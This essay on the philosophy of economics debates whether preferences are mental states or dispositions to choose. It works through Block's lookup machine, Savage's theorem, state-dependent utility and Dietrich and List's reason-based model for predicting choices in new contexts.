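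Their example is a cat that appears in the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. An observer could explain this by tracing the signals from the cat's nose through its nervous system to its legs, or by supposing that the cat wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the owner then lets the cat smell food in the living room, the second explanation yields a new prediction at once, because only the belief has changed. Revising the neural explanation for the new situation would take an unmanageable amount of information.

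The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hilary Putnam gave the classic reason for expecting this, which is *multiple realisation*. One psychological state can correspond to many different physical states. For example, two cats can both want food although their neurons are arranged and firing differently. A forecaster who had learned which firing patterns send one cat to the kitchen might have to start again with the next cat, but the description "it wants food and thinks there is some in the kitchen" applies to both.

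The argument concerns what is manageable and what carries over from one agent to another. It does not show that physical facts are insufficient for prediction. The philosopher Ned Block imagines a computer that starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body and uses Newton's laws to calculate what that person would type in reply to a message. If such a computer were possible, it would predict the person's behaviour without referring to beliefs or desires. Dietrich and List also accept brain measurements as evidence when these help decide between rival psychological theories, but they object to explaining choices by neurons instead of beliefs and preferences.

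### Guala's third position

Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), starts from multiple realisation too, but uses it against mentalism. For him a preference is a disposition to do B in circumstances C. Unlike a strict behaviourist, he includes the agent's beliefs in C, and so calls preferences "belief-dependent dispositions". He writes the structure as

C [+ causal basis] → B,

with brackets around the part that people can leave out when they explain a choice by a preference.

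Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has since refused it three times. The first time, remembering the illness made him feel sick. The second time, he didn't feel sick, but he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time, he refused out of habit. The mechanisms differ, but a friend ordering for Tony needs to know only that he prefers not to eat pepperoni pizza.

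The causal basis varies even more between different kinds of agent. Guala compares a car buyer with a university hiring committee. Car X is more comfortable and faster than Y, Y is more comfortable and better on price than Z, and Z is faster and better on price than X. A buyer who saves effort by choosing whichever car is better on more criteria will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The committee has three members and votes on candidates two at a time. The members' rankings, from best to worst, are Smith, Jones, Brown; Brown, Smith, Jones; and Jones, Brown, Smith. Smith therefore beats Jones, Jones beats Brown, and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one.

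The buyer and the committee have the same cyclic pattern of preference. The buyer's cycle comes from a mental shortcut, while the committee's comes from a voting rule, even though every member has an orderly ranking. Presenting the cars differently might break the buyer's cycle, but the committee's will last until somebody changes the rules. A forecaster who knew only the pattern would not know which change was likely to break it. Guala accepts that the more someone knows about the causal mechanisms, the better she should be able to predict behaviour across situations.

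Guala agrees with behaviourists that economists can use preferences without knowing what realises them, and can apply the concept far beyond human psychology. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one, and Guala counts this as a genuine preference because the crabs respond systematically to costs and benefits. But he agrees with mentalists that preferences are real causes, that they work together with unobservable beliefs, and that psychologists can help describe them. In Kahneman and Tversky's *prospect theory*, for instance, people's utility falls more steeply with losses than it rises with gains. Guala thinks the psychology in the theory explains why human preferences have this shape but leaves open what a preference is.

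Dietrich and List could accept nearly all of this and still call preferences mental, as a functionalist would. Guala thinks this misses what economists were arguing about, because behavioural economists wanted to study the mechanisms behind choice, while functionalists hoped to understand the mind without doing so. That objection is partly about terminology. His other objection matters more in practice. He doubts that any single science will explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and offers the slogan "sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". If he is right, knowing how people form preferences may be little help in predicting the choices of other kinds of agent.

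In his 2024 reply, Hausman finds this argument compelling. He accepts that committees, animals and robots can have preferences in Guala's sense, with a different causal basis from ours, and that his own account covers only human preferences. He keeps that account for humans, and says that a disposition to choose that depends on a person's beliefs is exactly what he means by a mental preference. He and Guala therefore seem to disagree about human choosers mainly over terminology.

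### A machine that looks up its answers

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that is a test case for all these positions. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. That view refines the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

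People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and typing speed is limited. Block imagines programmers who pick out all the conversations in which one party's replies make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say, and store them on a machine's tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

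Block considers the objection that nobody could build the machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences (a figure he calls utterly arbitrary) and a conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it even in principle. He also argues that the method would work for a robot's whole behaviour if its senses can distinguish only a finite number of inputs.

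Block's machine was designed for an argument about intelligence, but it can be adapted to preference. A robot could carry a table of what the woman in the canteen would take from every menu in every circumstance. She takes curry because she likes spicy food, and the robot takes it because the entry for that menu is "curry". A behaviourist who defines preferences as dispositions to choose has to say that both prefer curry. Guala's definition seems to give the same result, with the table as the causal basis of the robot's dispositions. For Dietrich and List, whether the robot prefers curry depends on whether anything in it plays the roles of belief and preference, and no part of a table that only pairs situations with actions obviously does. If they are right to look for such roles, the woman and the robot differ in what they prefer, or in whether they prefer anything, even though they make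 the same choices.

No forecast could reveal that difference, because the woman and the robot would take the same dish in every possible situation and give the same answer if asked why. Dietrich and List suggest that an agent's reports, or its behaviour in situations not yet observed, can often distinguish between rival explanations of a choice, but neither would here. Someone who knew all their dispositions would predict both agents perfectly and gain nothing from looking inside either.

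A mentalist can still insist that the woman's liking for spicy food explains her lunch, whereas a decision that a programmer made long ago explains the robot's. This difference gives anyone who wants to understand choices a reason to care about internal states, but it does not help to predict choices.

If a forecaster has only a record of choices, it matters how the agent works. Ten dishes make 1,013 menus of two or more dishes. If the co-worker knows that the woman chooses by a fixed ranking, nine choices can be enough to predict all the rest: the first dish over the second, the second over the third, and so on down to the tenth. The robot would make the same nine choices, but its table stores each entry separately, and nothing in the mechanism connects those nine to the other 1,004. The co-worker would have to read the remaining entries, which would also be using internal information.

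However, the information that justifies a prediction need not be about the agent's current internal state. If the co-worker learns that the programmers copied the robot's table from a woman who ranks her dishes, he can extrapolate from the robot's choices as confidently as from hers. A behaviourist can use that history as easily as a mentalist can.

The mentalist has a better argument based on the size of Block's table. An agent that copes with far more situations than it could store must choose by some more compact procedure, and Block thinks it absurd to suppose that people look up recorded answers. So some structure inside a person presumably connects her choices in different situations, and a forecaster who knew it could predict her choices in situations where he had never observed her. That structure need not consist of beliefs and preferences, since a collection of habits and rules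 of thumb can also be compact.

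## Why beliefs matter when information changes

An agent's habits can guide her through familiar situations, but a forecaster who knows only those habits may not be able to predict how she will respond to news. Her past choices depended on both what she believed and what she wanted, and news usually changes only what she believes. This is the basis of an objection to behaviourism that Beck calls the argument from belief.

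Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* (2023) illustrates why beliefs matter with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb and thinks she is dead, because he doesn't know she has taken a potion that simulates death. Unwilling to live without her, he takes poison, although he could have eloped with her. If preferring one thing to another means choosing it when both are available, then Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet, which is plainly false.

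A behaviourist could reply that economists use "preference" as a technical term, and that Romeo did prefer death in that sense. Hausman accepts that economists may define their terms as they like, but he denies that they work with this definition. The definition would also be of little use for predicting choices. If a messenger had told Romeo about the potion in time, a ranking of death above eloping would imply that he would still have taken the poison. Anyone who knew that Romeo wanted a life with Juliet, and that he thought he had lost it, would have predicted that he would put the poison down.

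When Donald Trump won the presidency, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed shutting the prisons down. Hausman points out that economists explain the rise by investors' desire for a higher return and their new beliefs about prison shares. Investors' earlier trades in those shares reflected different beliefs, so a ranking of shares based on those trades would not have predicted the rise.

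Defining preferences by hypothetical choices does not help either. Hausman imagines giving King Charles a blue button that keeps the United States in NATO and a red one that takes it out. Nobody can predict which button he would press without knowing what he thinks the buttons do.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, accepted that choices reveal preferences when we can take beliefs as given. Economists often do this by assuming that people's beliefs are true. That is reasonable for someone choosing between familiar dishes in a canteen, but much less so for someone who is mistaken or about to learn something.

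### Two people with umbrellas

Suppose carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of inconvenience and getting wet causes L units. Someone who thinks it will rain with probability p expects 1 unit of inconvenience if she takes the umbrella and pL units if she leaves it at home, so she takes it when pL is greater than 1. Anna thinks rain is as likely as not and moderately dislikes getting wet, so her p is 0.5 and her L is 4. Ben thinks rain is unlikely but hates getting wet, so his p is 0.2 and his L is 10. For both, pL is 2, so both carry umbrellas.

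Both then hear and believe a weather forecast that gives a 0.15 chance of rain. Anna now expects to lose 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 by leaving her umbrella, so she leaves it. Ben expects to lose 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so he carries his. An observer who had seen only that both of them carried umbrellas before could not have predicted this difference.

He would have done no better after watching them for a hundred mornings on which their beliefs stayed the same. Giving them heavier and heavier umbrellas would not have helped either, because both would have stopped carrying them when the burden reached 2.

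Anna and Ben can choose differently when their information changes. On mornings with a forecast they trust, Anna carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 0.25 and Ben when it is above 0.1, since these are the probabilities at which pL equals 1. An observer who had seen enough such mornings could predict what each would do at 0.15 from a direct mapping of forecasts to choices, without mentioning beliefs or costs. The example is therefore a problem for an observer who has seen people choose in only one state of information, but it doesn't show that he needs anything other than choices in principle.

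He could also ask them how likely they think rain is. If Anna says 0.5, and he already knows that she would put up with a carrying cost of up to 2, then her cost of getting wet is 2 / 0.5 = 4. Ben's answer of 0.2 gives 2 / 0.2 = 10. He learns more from these two answers than he would from observing another hundred mornings of the same kind.

Both methods assume that people believe the forecast. If Anna gives equal weight to the forecast and her earlier opinion, her new probability is 0.325, pL is 1.3, and she still carries the umbrella. The observer therefore has to know both what she believes and how she revises her beliefs.

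### Recovering beliefs and utilities together

Some decision theorists hoped that enough choices of the right kind would suffice on their own. The best-known result is by the statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage treated an act as a list of its outcomes in each possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, means getting wet if it rains and not having to carry it if it doesn't.

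The basic method is to ask people to bet. Offer Anna a choice between £10 if it rains tomorrow and £10 if someone draws one of 40 winning tickets from a box of 100. The prize is the same, so how much she likes money should make no difference, and she should take the bet that she thinks more likely to pay. The experimenter then changes the number of winning tickets until she has no preference between the two bets. That happens at 50 tickets for Anna and at 20 for Ben, which gives their probabilities of rain. (The experimenter can check that they regard the tickets as equally likely by seeing whether they care which tickets win.)

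We can also use the tickets to measure how much Anna and Ben dislike getting wet. The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so we can give staying dry without an umbrella a utility of 0 and carrying an umbrella a utility of −1. Anna chooses between carrying the umbrella and drawing one of 100 tickets, some of which get her wet while the rest let her stay dry without it. She is indifferent when 25 of the tickets get her wet, so 0.25 × u(wet) = −1 and u(wet) = −4. Ben is indifferent at 10 tickets, so his u(wet) is −10.

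Savage proved that if an agent's choices among all possible acts satisfy his axioms, there is a probability function p and a utility function u such that she always chooses the act f with the highest expected utility, Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of f in state s. Assuming each outcome has the same utility in every state, p is unique, and u is unique except for its zero point and unit.

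The axioms are demanding because the agent must rank all the possible acts, and her ranking must satisfy the *sure-thing principle*. This principle implies that if two acts differ only in what happens when it rains, her choice between them does not depend on their shared outcome in dry weather. Her preferences must also stay the same while the experimenter collects her choices.

The most important assumption for separating belief from preference is that an outcome is worth the same to the agent whichever state occurs. Suppose Anna bets on tomorrow's weather, and the prize is an ice cream to eat that day. If she enjoys ice cream only in the heat, she may bet on a hot day even though she thinks a cold one is more likely, so her bet would be a poor guide to her probabilities. The economists Kőszegi and Rabin rely on the same assumption in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008).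 They describe someone who accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next coin flip will differ from the recent ones. She might simply like betting on change, but if her taste for money doesn't depend on coin flips, she must believe that the other side is "due". Kőszegi and Rabin find the false belief far more plausible than the taste. The difference matters for prediction because a convincing lesson in probability should end the habit if it comes from a false belief, but not if it comes from a taste.

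Savage's axioms would expose Anna's taste for ice cream in hot weather, since she would bet on the cold day if the prize were money. But they don't expose every case. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof. Take any agent who fits Savage's formula and thinks every state possible. Replace her probabilities p with any others, q, that also give every state some chance, and multiply her utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). Then

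Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)),

so every act has the same expected utility as before. The two descriptions therefore imply the same choices among all acts, and both satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

Anna's case shows why a forecaster should care. The usual description gives her a 0.5 probability of rain. A rival description gives her 0.2 and compensates by multiplying her utilities by 2.5 (0.5/0.2) when it rains and by 0.625 (0.5/0.8) when it is dry. Walking unburdened has a utility of 0 under both descriptions.

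| | Usual description | Rival description |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella in the rain | −1 | −2.5 |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella in dry weather | −1 | −0.625 |
| Utility of getting wet | −4 | −10 |
| Expected utility of carrying it | −1 | −1 |
| Expected utility of leaving it | −2 | −2 |
| Carrying it, if she comes to think rain has a chance of 0.15 | −1 | −0.91 |
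| Leaving it, if she comes to think rain has a chance of 0.15 | −0.6 | −1.5 |

Before the forecast, she would have made the same bets on the weather under either description. If she adopts 0.15 as her own probability, she will leave the umbrella behind under the usual description and carry it under the rival one.

This difficulty depends on the kind of news. Suppose Anna sees dark clouds instead of hearing a number, and the forecaster uses Bayes' rule to revise her probabilities under each description, with the same assumptions about how often clouds come before rain. The weights p(s)/q(s) cancel again, and both descriptions imply the same choice. So a forecaster can sometimes predict how evidence will affect her choice without knowing which probabilities are really hers, but he needs to know them when he plans to replace them with an outside figure.

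Decision theorists disagree about how to solve this problem. Many think choices can identify beliefs only when the agent can influence which state occurs, as a householder can make a fire less likely. Baccelli argues that such influence isn't necessary and that theories other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem, though he doesn't think this makes it any less embarrassing for those who want to use choices alone. Another option is to ask people what they believe. That breaks the rule that only choices count as evidence, but a forecaster has no reason to keep the rule if the answers improve predictions.

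### Why ordinary records fall short

Even if utility is the same in every state, few real records contain the choices that Savage's method needs. The umbrella example has two states and three outcomes, so there are 3² = 9 possible acts and 36 pairs. Anna faces only one of these pairs in everyday life. Some of the other acts are absurd, such as one that gets her soaked only if it does not rain. An experimenter could ask her about them, but they will not appear in a record of her everyday choices.

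Researchers often fill the gap by assuming what people believe. Hausman mentions a study by Henderson and colleagues (2011) that took what Kenyan households would pay to protect their water sources and calculated from it what parents would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. The calculation depends on what parents think causes diarrhoea and how much they expect cleaner water to help. Parents who doubt that cleaner water helps much may pay little for it even if they would pay a lot to keep their children well. If a health campaign convinced them that it helps, their spending could rise sharply. A forecaster who had taken their low payments to mean that they cared little about their children's health would not predict this rise.

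A better approach is to deliberately collect choices under different information. *Revealed Beliefs and the Marriage Market Return to Education* does this by asking parents in Rajasthan to make hypothetical choices and varying how much they are told about uncertain outcomes. The paper proves that this variation can identify beliefs as well as preferences, and uses it to estimate what parents believe about how a girl's education and age at marriage relate to the quality of her match. The method resembles watching Anna and Ben under different weather forecasts, but it needs a specially designed survey and relies on what parents say they would choose.

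Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that knowing someone's beliefs is still not enough to infer her preferences from a choice, because people also make mistakes. His investor wants larger returns and believes that a fund invested in soybeans will earn more than a mutual fund with the same risk, but she buys the mutual fund because of a slip or a sudden emotion. An observer who knew her belief and saw the purchase would wrongly conclude that she preferred lower returns. If we instead took the purchase to show what she really believed, Berneman notes, we could learn her beliefs only after she chose, so we couldn't use them to predict the choice. It is more sensible to treat one purchase as weak evidence and look for a pattern over many.

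### Thoma's limited mentalism

Thoma answers the argument from belief by allowing beliefs only in the description of the options. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for a good description. It should be consistent with the agent's beliefs about her actions and their consequences, provided those beliefs are consistent with one another. It should also include any feature of the situation, as the agent perceives it, whose presence or absence would change some of her choices.

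On this approach, Romeo chose death over living without Juliet, not over eloping with her. This description is true and makes his choice easy to understand. Similarly, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who records that Sam chose wasabi will expect him to eat more of it, but one who records that he chose what he thought was avocado cream will not.

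Mistaken beliefs are only one reason to describe options carefully. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who chooses among candidates in a pile only by position, preferring the top to the bottom. An observer who thinks this person picked the best candidate will make a bad prediction when somebody shuffles the pile. Thoma's second condition avoids this error by including each candidate's position in the description.

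A single theory can cover agents who decide in very different ways if it leaves out their motives. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, requires only that agents respond consistently to what they believe or register about their surroundings. She also doubts that people have the detailed preferences that mentalists need, such as preferring coffee in the morning when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. People have simpler desires, which she thinks economists can infer from a pattern of choices.

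Limited mentalism gives a forecaster a better record of the past because it distinguishes Anna's choice to take an umbrella at a 50 per cent risk of a soaking from Ben's choice to take one at a 20 per cent risk. If both maximise expected utility, getting wet must be more than twice as bad as carrying an umbrella for Anna, and more than five times as bad for Ben. At the new forecast's 15 per cent risk, they would carry one only if getting wet were more than 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times as bad, so one morning each isn't enough to predict what they will do. With a few more mornings on which he knew their beliefs, the forecaster could narrow the range.

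Predicting the response to a new option is harder. When the canteen first serves ramen, the co-worker has to describe it as the woman will see it. Her past choices suggest that she will leave it if she takes it for another soup, but might try it if she notices the chilli. Those choices are good evidence that spiciness matters to her, but not of whether she will realise that the ramen is spicy. To predict that, he needs to know what the menu says, whether she reads it, and whether she has heard of ramen. He can often find this out without knowing anything about her motives, which is a point in Thoma's favour, but he still needs information about her mind that her past choices do not provide.

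Beck objects that the second condition reintroduces motives. In his view, a perceived feature changes someone's choices because her preferences track it, so an economist who looks for such features is in effect looking for preferences. This does not seem to follow where there are choices to compare. The co-worker can discover that the woman responds to chilli by comparing what she chooses with and without it, and he needs no theory of why. Beck's point has more force where a feature is new to her. If the ramen comes with a raw egg, her earlier lunches do not show whether she will care about it, and the co-worker cannot use Thoma's condition to decide whether the egg belongs in the description until he knows how she would choose. He might make a reasonable guess from her squeamishness about undercooked food, but he would be guessing about what motivates her.

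Hausman replies that if an agent's beliefs help to define her options, we can no longer observe her choices without information about her beliefs. We can see that Anna has picked up an umbrella, but not that she chose it over a 50 per cent risk of getting wet. Samuelson wanted to base economics on choices because they could be observed, and limited mentalism gives up that advantage. Hausman is right, and his point counts against anyone who says that choices are the only evidence economists need. But it doesn't show that preferences are internal states, because Thoma can admit that she needs evidence about beliefs and still say that preferring is only choosing.

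He adds that Thoma's suggestion doesn't answer his other objections, including the one about outcomes that nobody can choose. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth because he expects her to accept, and she refuses him. He most wants her to accept, but would rather stay silent than be refused. He believes he is choosing between marrying her and staying silent, so his choice shows that he prefers marriage to silence. It doesn't show how he ranks silence against a refusal, which a forecaster must know to predict whether he would have proposed if someone had told him her opinion of him beforehand. Thoma could say that the ranking consists in what Darcy would do if he expected a refusal. That answer is coherent, but what he would do is exactly what the forecaster is trying to predict, and Darcy's pride is better evidence of it than his proposal.

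## Extending observed choices to unobserved contexts

The woman's earlier lunches are evidence about whether she will choose the ramen only if she picks dishes for properties, such as spiciness, that old and new dishes can share. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that consumers' preferences among goods depend on the goods' characteristics. Dietrich and List develop this idea in their reason-based model of choice. They add that the properties people care about can change with the context, and they specify how to use a record of past choices to predict a choice in a new situation.

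### Options as bundles of properties

The forecaster starts with a list, P, of properties that might affect the agent's choices. Some, such as a yoghurt being low-fat, belong to an option wherever it appears. Others are *relational*, such as being the cheapest yoghurt on display, and depend on what else is available. *Context properties*, such as music playing in the shop, describe only the context.

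P(x, K) is the set of listed properties that option x has in context K. An agent usually cares about only some of them. The *motivational salience function*, M, gives the set M(K) of properties that she cares about in context K, so she sees option x as the bundle

x_K = P(x, K) ∩ M(K),

which contains the properties that the option has and that she cares about. A *fundamental preference relation*, written ≥, ranks these bundles, and she chooses

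C(K) = {x in K : x_K ≥ y_K for every y in K}.

This is the earlier formula for choosing by a preference relation, with bundles in place of options. The ranking of bundles is the same in every context. M can vary only if the context properties do. A forecaster who thinks that the woman cared about fat on Monday but not on Tuesday has to name a listed context property that differed between the two days.

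Dietrich and List give the example of Weak-willed William, a dinner guest who likes big pieces of fruit but thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. From a basket with two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If the host adds a small chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes William forget his manners and he takes the banana. No ranking of the fruits fits both choices. Dietrich and List fit them with a model in which William cares about size and politeness when there is no chocolate in the basket, and only about size when there is.

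The forecaster can see which fruits are in the basket, but he can only guess which of their properties William cares about. The model keeps his observations separate from his guesses. Treating each bundle as an option would preserve the classical theory and might seem simpler, but it would lose this separation. The model can also represent changes of wording, because two properties may be true of exactly the same options. For example, "80% fat-free" and "20% fat" describe the same yoghurts, but a shopper may respond to them differently.

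The model is less suited to mistaken beliefs. A bundle contains only properties that the option really has, so an agent can overlook a property but cannot perceive one that isn't there. Sam, for instance, mistook wasabi for avocado cream, but the bundle cannot include "is avocado cream" because the wasabi wasn't. The forecaster can avoid this problem by listing "looks like avocado cream", but then he has to know how things look to Sam. The model also doesn't include probabilities, so it doesn't replace expected utility in cases like the umbrellas.

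Whether the model fits someone's choices, and what it predicts, depends on which properties are listed. If two yoghurts match on every listed property and the woman always takes one and never the other, no M and ≥ fit her behaviour. Dietrich and List prove that some M and ≥ fit a choice function exactly when it treats options with the same listed properties alike and satisfies a version of Revelation Coherence stated for bundles. But a list that is too detailed fits any choices and predicts nothing, as does a ranking whose options are described too finely. Dietrich and List compare drawing up the list to choosing the variables for a regression, where a statistician can include many variables but not an unlimited number.

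A forecaster whose hypothesis fails can always rescue it by adding a property, much as Urbain Le Verrier postulated an extra planet, Vulcan, in the nineteenth century to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory. Dietrich and List reply to this objection that every theory of choice has the same weakness, and that it is only less visible in the classical theory because it lies in how the options are specified.

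### Three ways to predict

Suppose the canteen offers three yoghurts, all in plastic pots: strawberry, plain and frozen plain. The co-worker has noted that the woman takes the strawberry on cool days, whether or not the canteen is playing music. On hot days, when there has never been any music, she takes the frozen plain.

His list contains "fruit-flavoured", "frozen", "in a glass jar", "hot day" and "music". He hypothesises that she cares only about whether a yoghurt is fruit-flavoured on cool days and only about whether it is frozen on hot days, and that she prefers a yoghurt with the property she cares about to one without it. On this hypothesis, she sees the strawberry yoghurt as {fruit-flavoured} on a cool day and the frozen one as {frozen} on a hot day, and in each case she sees the other two as empty bundles. This fits everything in his notes.

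The *cautious predictor* gives a forecast only if the new menu offers exactly the same bundles of listed properties as some menu in the record. Suppose a new supplier's strawberry yoghurt has an even number of letters on its label, where the old one had an odd number. The number of letters isn't a listed property, so on a cool day the new menu matches an old one, and the predictor forecasts that she will take the strawberry.

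Next, the supplier puts the strawberry yoghurt in a glass jar. Its bundle of listed properties is now {fruit-flavoured, in a glass jar}, which is not in the record, so the cautious predictor gives no forecast. But the co-worker's hypothesis is that she doesn't care about jars. The *semi-courageous predictor* therefore compares only the properties she cares about. It requires a recorded situation with the same context properties as the new one, from which the co-worker can infer what she will care about. It also requires a recorded situation, possibly a different one, in which she saw the same set of bundles, from which he can infer what she chooses from that set. Earlier cool days meet both requirements, so the forecast is again the strawberry.

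If the canteen then plays music on a hot day, the semi-courageous predictor gives no forecast, because the record includes hot days and days with music but no day with both. The *courageous predictor* ignores context properties that have never affected what the agent cares about. It counts a context property as *causally relevant* if two recorded situations differ in it, the agent cares about different things in them, and no other recorded situation falls between them.

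Heat is causally relevant because, on days without music, she cares about different things in hot and cool weather. Music is not causally relevant, because it made no difference on cool days. The difference in what she cared about between a cool day with music and a hot day without it doesn't show that music matters, since those days also differ in heat and a cool day without music falls between them. The courageous predictor therefore treats the new day like any other hot day and predicts that she will choose the frozen plain.

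| New situation | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool day, different number of letters on the label | Strawberry | Strawberry | Strawberry |
| Cool day, strawberry in a glass jar | No forecast | Strawberry | Strawberry |
| Hot day with music | No forecast | No forecast | Frozen plain |

The courageous predictor is riskier than the example suggests. If the canteen had never played music, no two recorded situations would differ in whether music was playing, so music would not count as causally relevant. The predictor would still make the same forecast for a hot day with music, although the co-worker would have no evidence that music does not affect her choice. The predictor is more cautious when two factors have always changed together. If every hot day in the record had music and every cool day had none, both heat and music would count as causally relevant, and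 the co-worker would get no forecast for a hot day without music.

All three predictors forecast that the agent will choose the same bundle she chose from a matching menu in the record, so they don't need the ranking of bundles. The forecast goes beyond the record only because of the claim about which properties she ignores. Dietrich and List mention a bolder version that doesn't require a matching menu and gives a forecast whenever ≥ picks out a best bundle from those on offer. That version does need the ranking, but the forecaster has to trust it for combinations that the agent has never faced.

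### What must stay the same in the agent

Dietrich and List prove a theorem that gives, for each predictor, a condition under which all its forecasts are correct:

- The cautious predictor is accurate if some M and ≥, not necessarily the forecaster's, fit all the agent's choices, observed and unobserved.
- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if the forecaster's own M and ≥ fit all those choices once he extends M to the new contexts.
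- The courageous predictor is accurate if the same is true and the extended M has no causally relevant context properties beyond those he has already found.

Cautious forecasts require only that the woman keep choosing by properties on the list. The co-worker can be wrong about which of them she cares about, because a new menu with the same listed properties as an old one also has the same properties she cares about. She then sees the options in the same way and chooses the same bundle.

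Semi-courageous forecasts also require that the observer is right about what the shopper cares about in each kind of context he has observed, and that her ranking of bundles does not change. Suppose she won't buy yoghurt in glass because a jar once broke in her bag. Every yoghurt in the record came in plastic, so her choices could not have shown this, and he would wrongly forecast that she would take the strawberry yoghurt in a glass jar.

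Courageous forecasts also require that nothing new in the context changes what the agent cares about. Suppose an observer has watched William only at parties without chocolate. There he chose exactly as Polite Pauline did, another of Dietrich and List's guests, who is polite whatever is in the basket. Both took an apple from a basket with two small apples, a big banana and a small plum. The host now replaces the plum with a small chocolate-covered pear. The courageous predictor forecasts that both will take an apple again, which is right for Pauline and wrong for William. If chocolate was on the observer's list, the semi-courageous predictor would give no forecast for either guest.

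No choice record can establish that these conditions hold, because they are partly about choices that nobody has observed. Dietrich and List think the conditions are more credible when the record is large and representative, such as a random sample of all the contexts of interest. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, describes the opposite extreme, a record in which the agent never had more than one option. The model fits such a record trivially, and the fit is no evidence about other choices. A varied record is better, but asking for one helps least when the situation is really new. A random sample of William's parties would probably include some with chocolate, so chocolate would not be new.

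### Medium or second-largest?

Dietrich and List also discuss a version of Sen's polite dinner guest, from a 1993 article. The host offers the guest a small, a medium and a large slice of cake, and he takes the medium one. He may like slices of that size, or he may think it rude to take the largest and so take the second-largest.

Suppose the list contains only "medium" and "second-largest". On the first hypothesis, he cares only about whether a slice is medium, so he sees one slice as {medium} and the other two as empty bundles. On the politeness hypothesis, he sees the same slice as {second-largest} and the other two as empty bundles. Both hypotheses fit his choice, and would still fit if he chose the same way on a hundred evenings with the same three sizes.

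Then the host offers a medium, a large and a huge slice. Until now the medium slice had always been the second-largest, but this time the large one is, so the cautious predictor gives no forecast. The semi-courageous predictor makes a forecast under either hypothesis, because the guest would again see one slice with the property he cares about and two without it. He will take the medium slice if he likes medium slices, and the large one if he is being polite.

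He might instead prefer whichever slice is in the middle. Psychologists have documented a "compromise effect", in which people are more likely to choose an option when it becomes the middle one on the menu. A guest who always takes the middle slice would also take the large one here. The host could distinguish him from the polite guest by offering five slices.

| Motive | Small, medium, large | Medium, large, huge | Tiny, small, medium, large, huge |
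|---|---|---|---|
| Likes medium slices | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Takes the second-largest out of politeness | Medium | Large | Large |
| Takes the middle slice | Medium | Large | Medium |

A forecaster has to predict the guest's choice from the second menu before the guest makes it. Dietrich and List suggest several ways to choose between hypotheses that fit the same record. One is to count a property as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choices. Another is to prefer hypotheses on which the agent cares about few properties and these seldom change. Neither helps in the cake example, because each hypothesis involves a single property and no recorded choice distinguishes between them.

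Dietrich and List also recommend evidence other than choices, such as what people say or how their brains respond to particular properties. If the guest says he couldn't take the biggest slice, the forecaster has a reason to expect him to take the large slice from the second menu. They conjecture that people know more about which properties they care about than about what makes them care. If so, William's account of his manners may be reliable for an ordinary basket, but he may not know that the smell of chocolate affects them.

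Rival hypotheses can also differ in how many forecasts they allow. Dietrich and List prove that for any M and ≥, an alternative pair yields the same choices while the agent cares about the same properties in every context. In the yoghurt example, the woman could always care about fruit, freezing and the weather, and rank fruit-flavoured yoghurts highest in cool weather and frozen ones highest in hot weather. This hypothesis fits her recorded choices as well as the co-worker's does.

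Suppose that on a hot day the canteen offers strawberry, plain and, for the first time, frozen strawberry yoghurt. If the co-worker's hypothesis is right and she doesn't care about fruit in hot weather, she sees one frozen yoghurt and two others, as on earlier hot days, so we predict that she will choose the frozen strawberry. On the alternative hypothesis, she sees a combination of fruit, freezing and heat that is not in the record, so even the courageous predictor makes no forecast. The fewer properties an agent cares about, the more often a new situation will look to her like an old one.

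### Does the model favour mentalism?

Dietrich and List think an explanation with no basis in the agent's psychology is more likely to fail in new contexts, because it fits the observed choices by coincidence. If they are right, even a forecaster who only wants to predict choices should care about psychology. This would add a practical argument to their general case for mentalism, which rests on comparing mental states to electrons.

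But a behaviourist can use all three predictors. She can treat M and ≥ as a compact summary of what an agent would choose, so that "he cares about politeness" means only that his choices depend on which slice is the second-largest. She can also use the accuracy theorem, because its conditions concern only the agent's choices. A hypothesis that was right about everything the guest would choose would satisfy them even if it was wrong about his mind.

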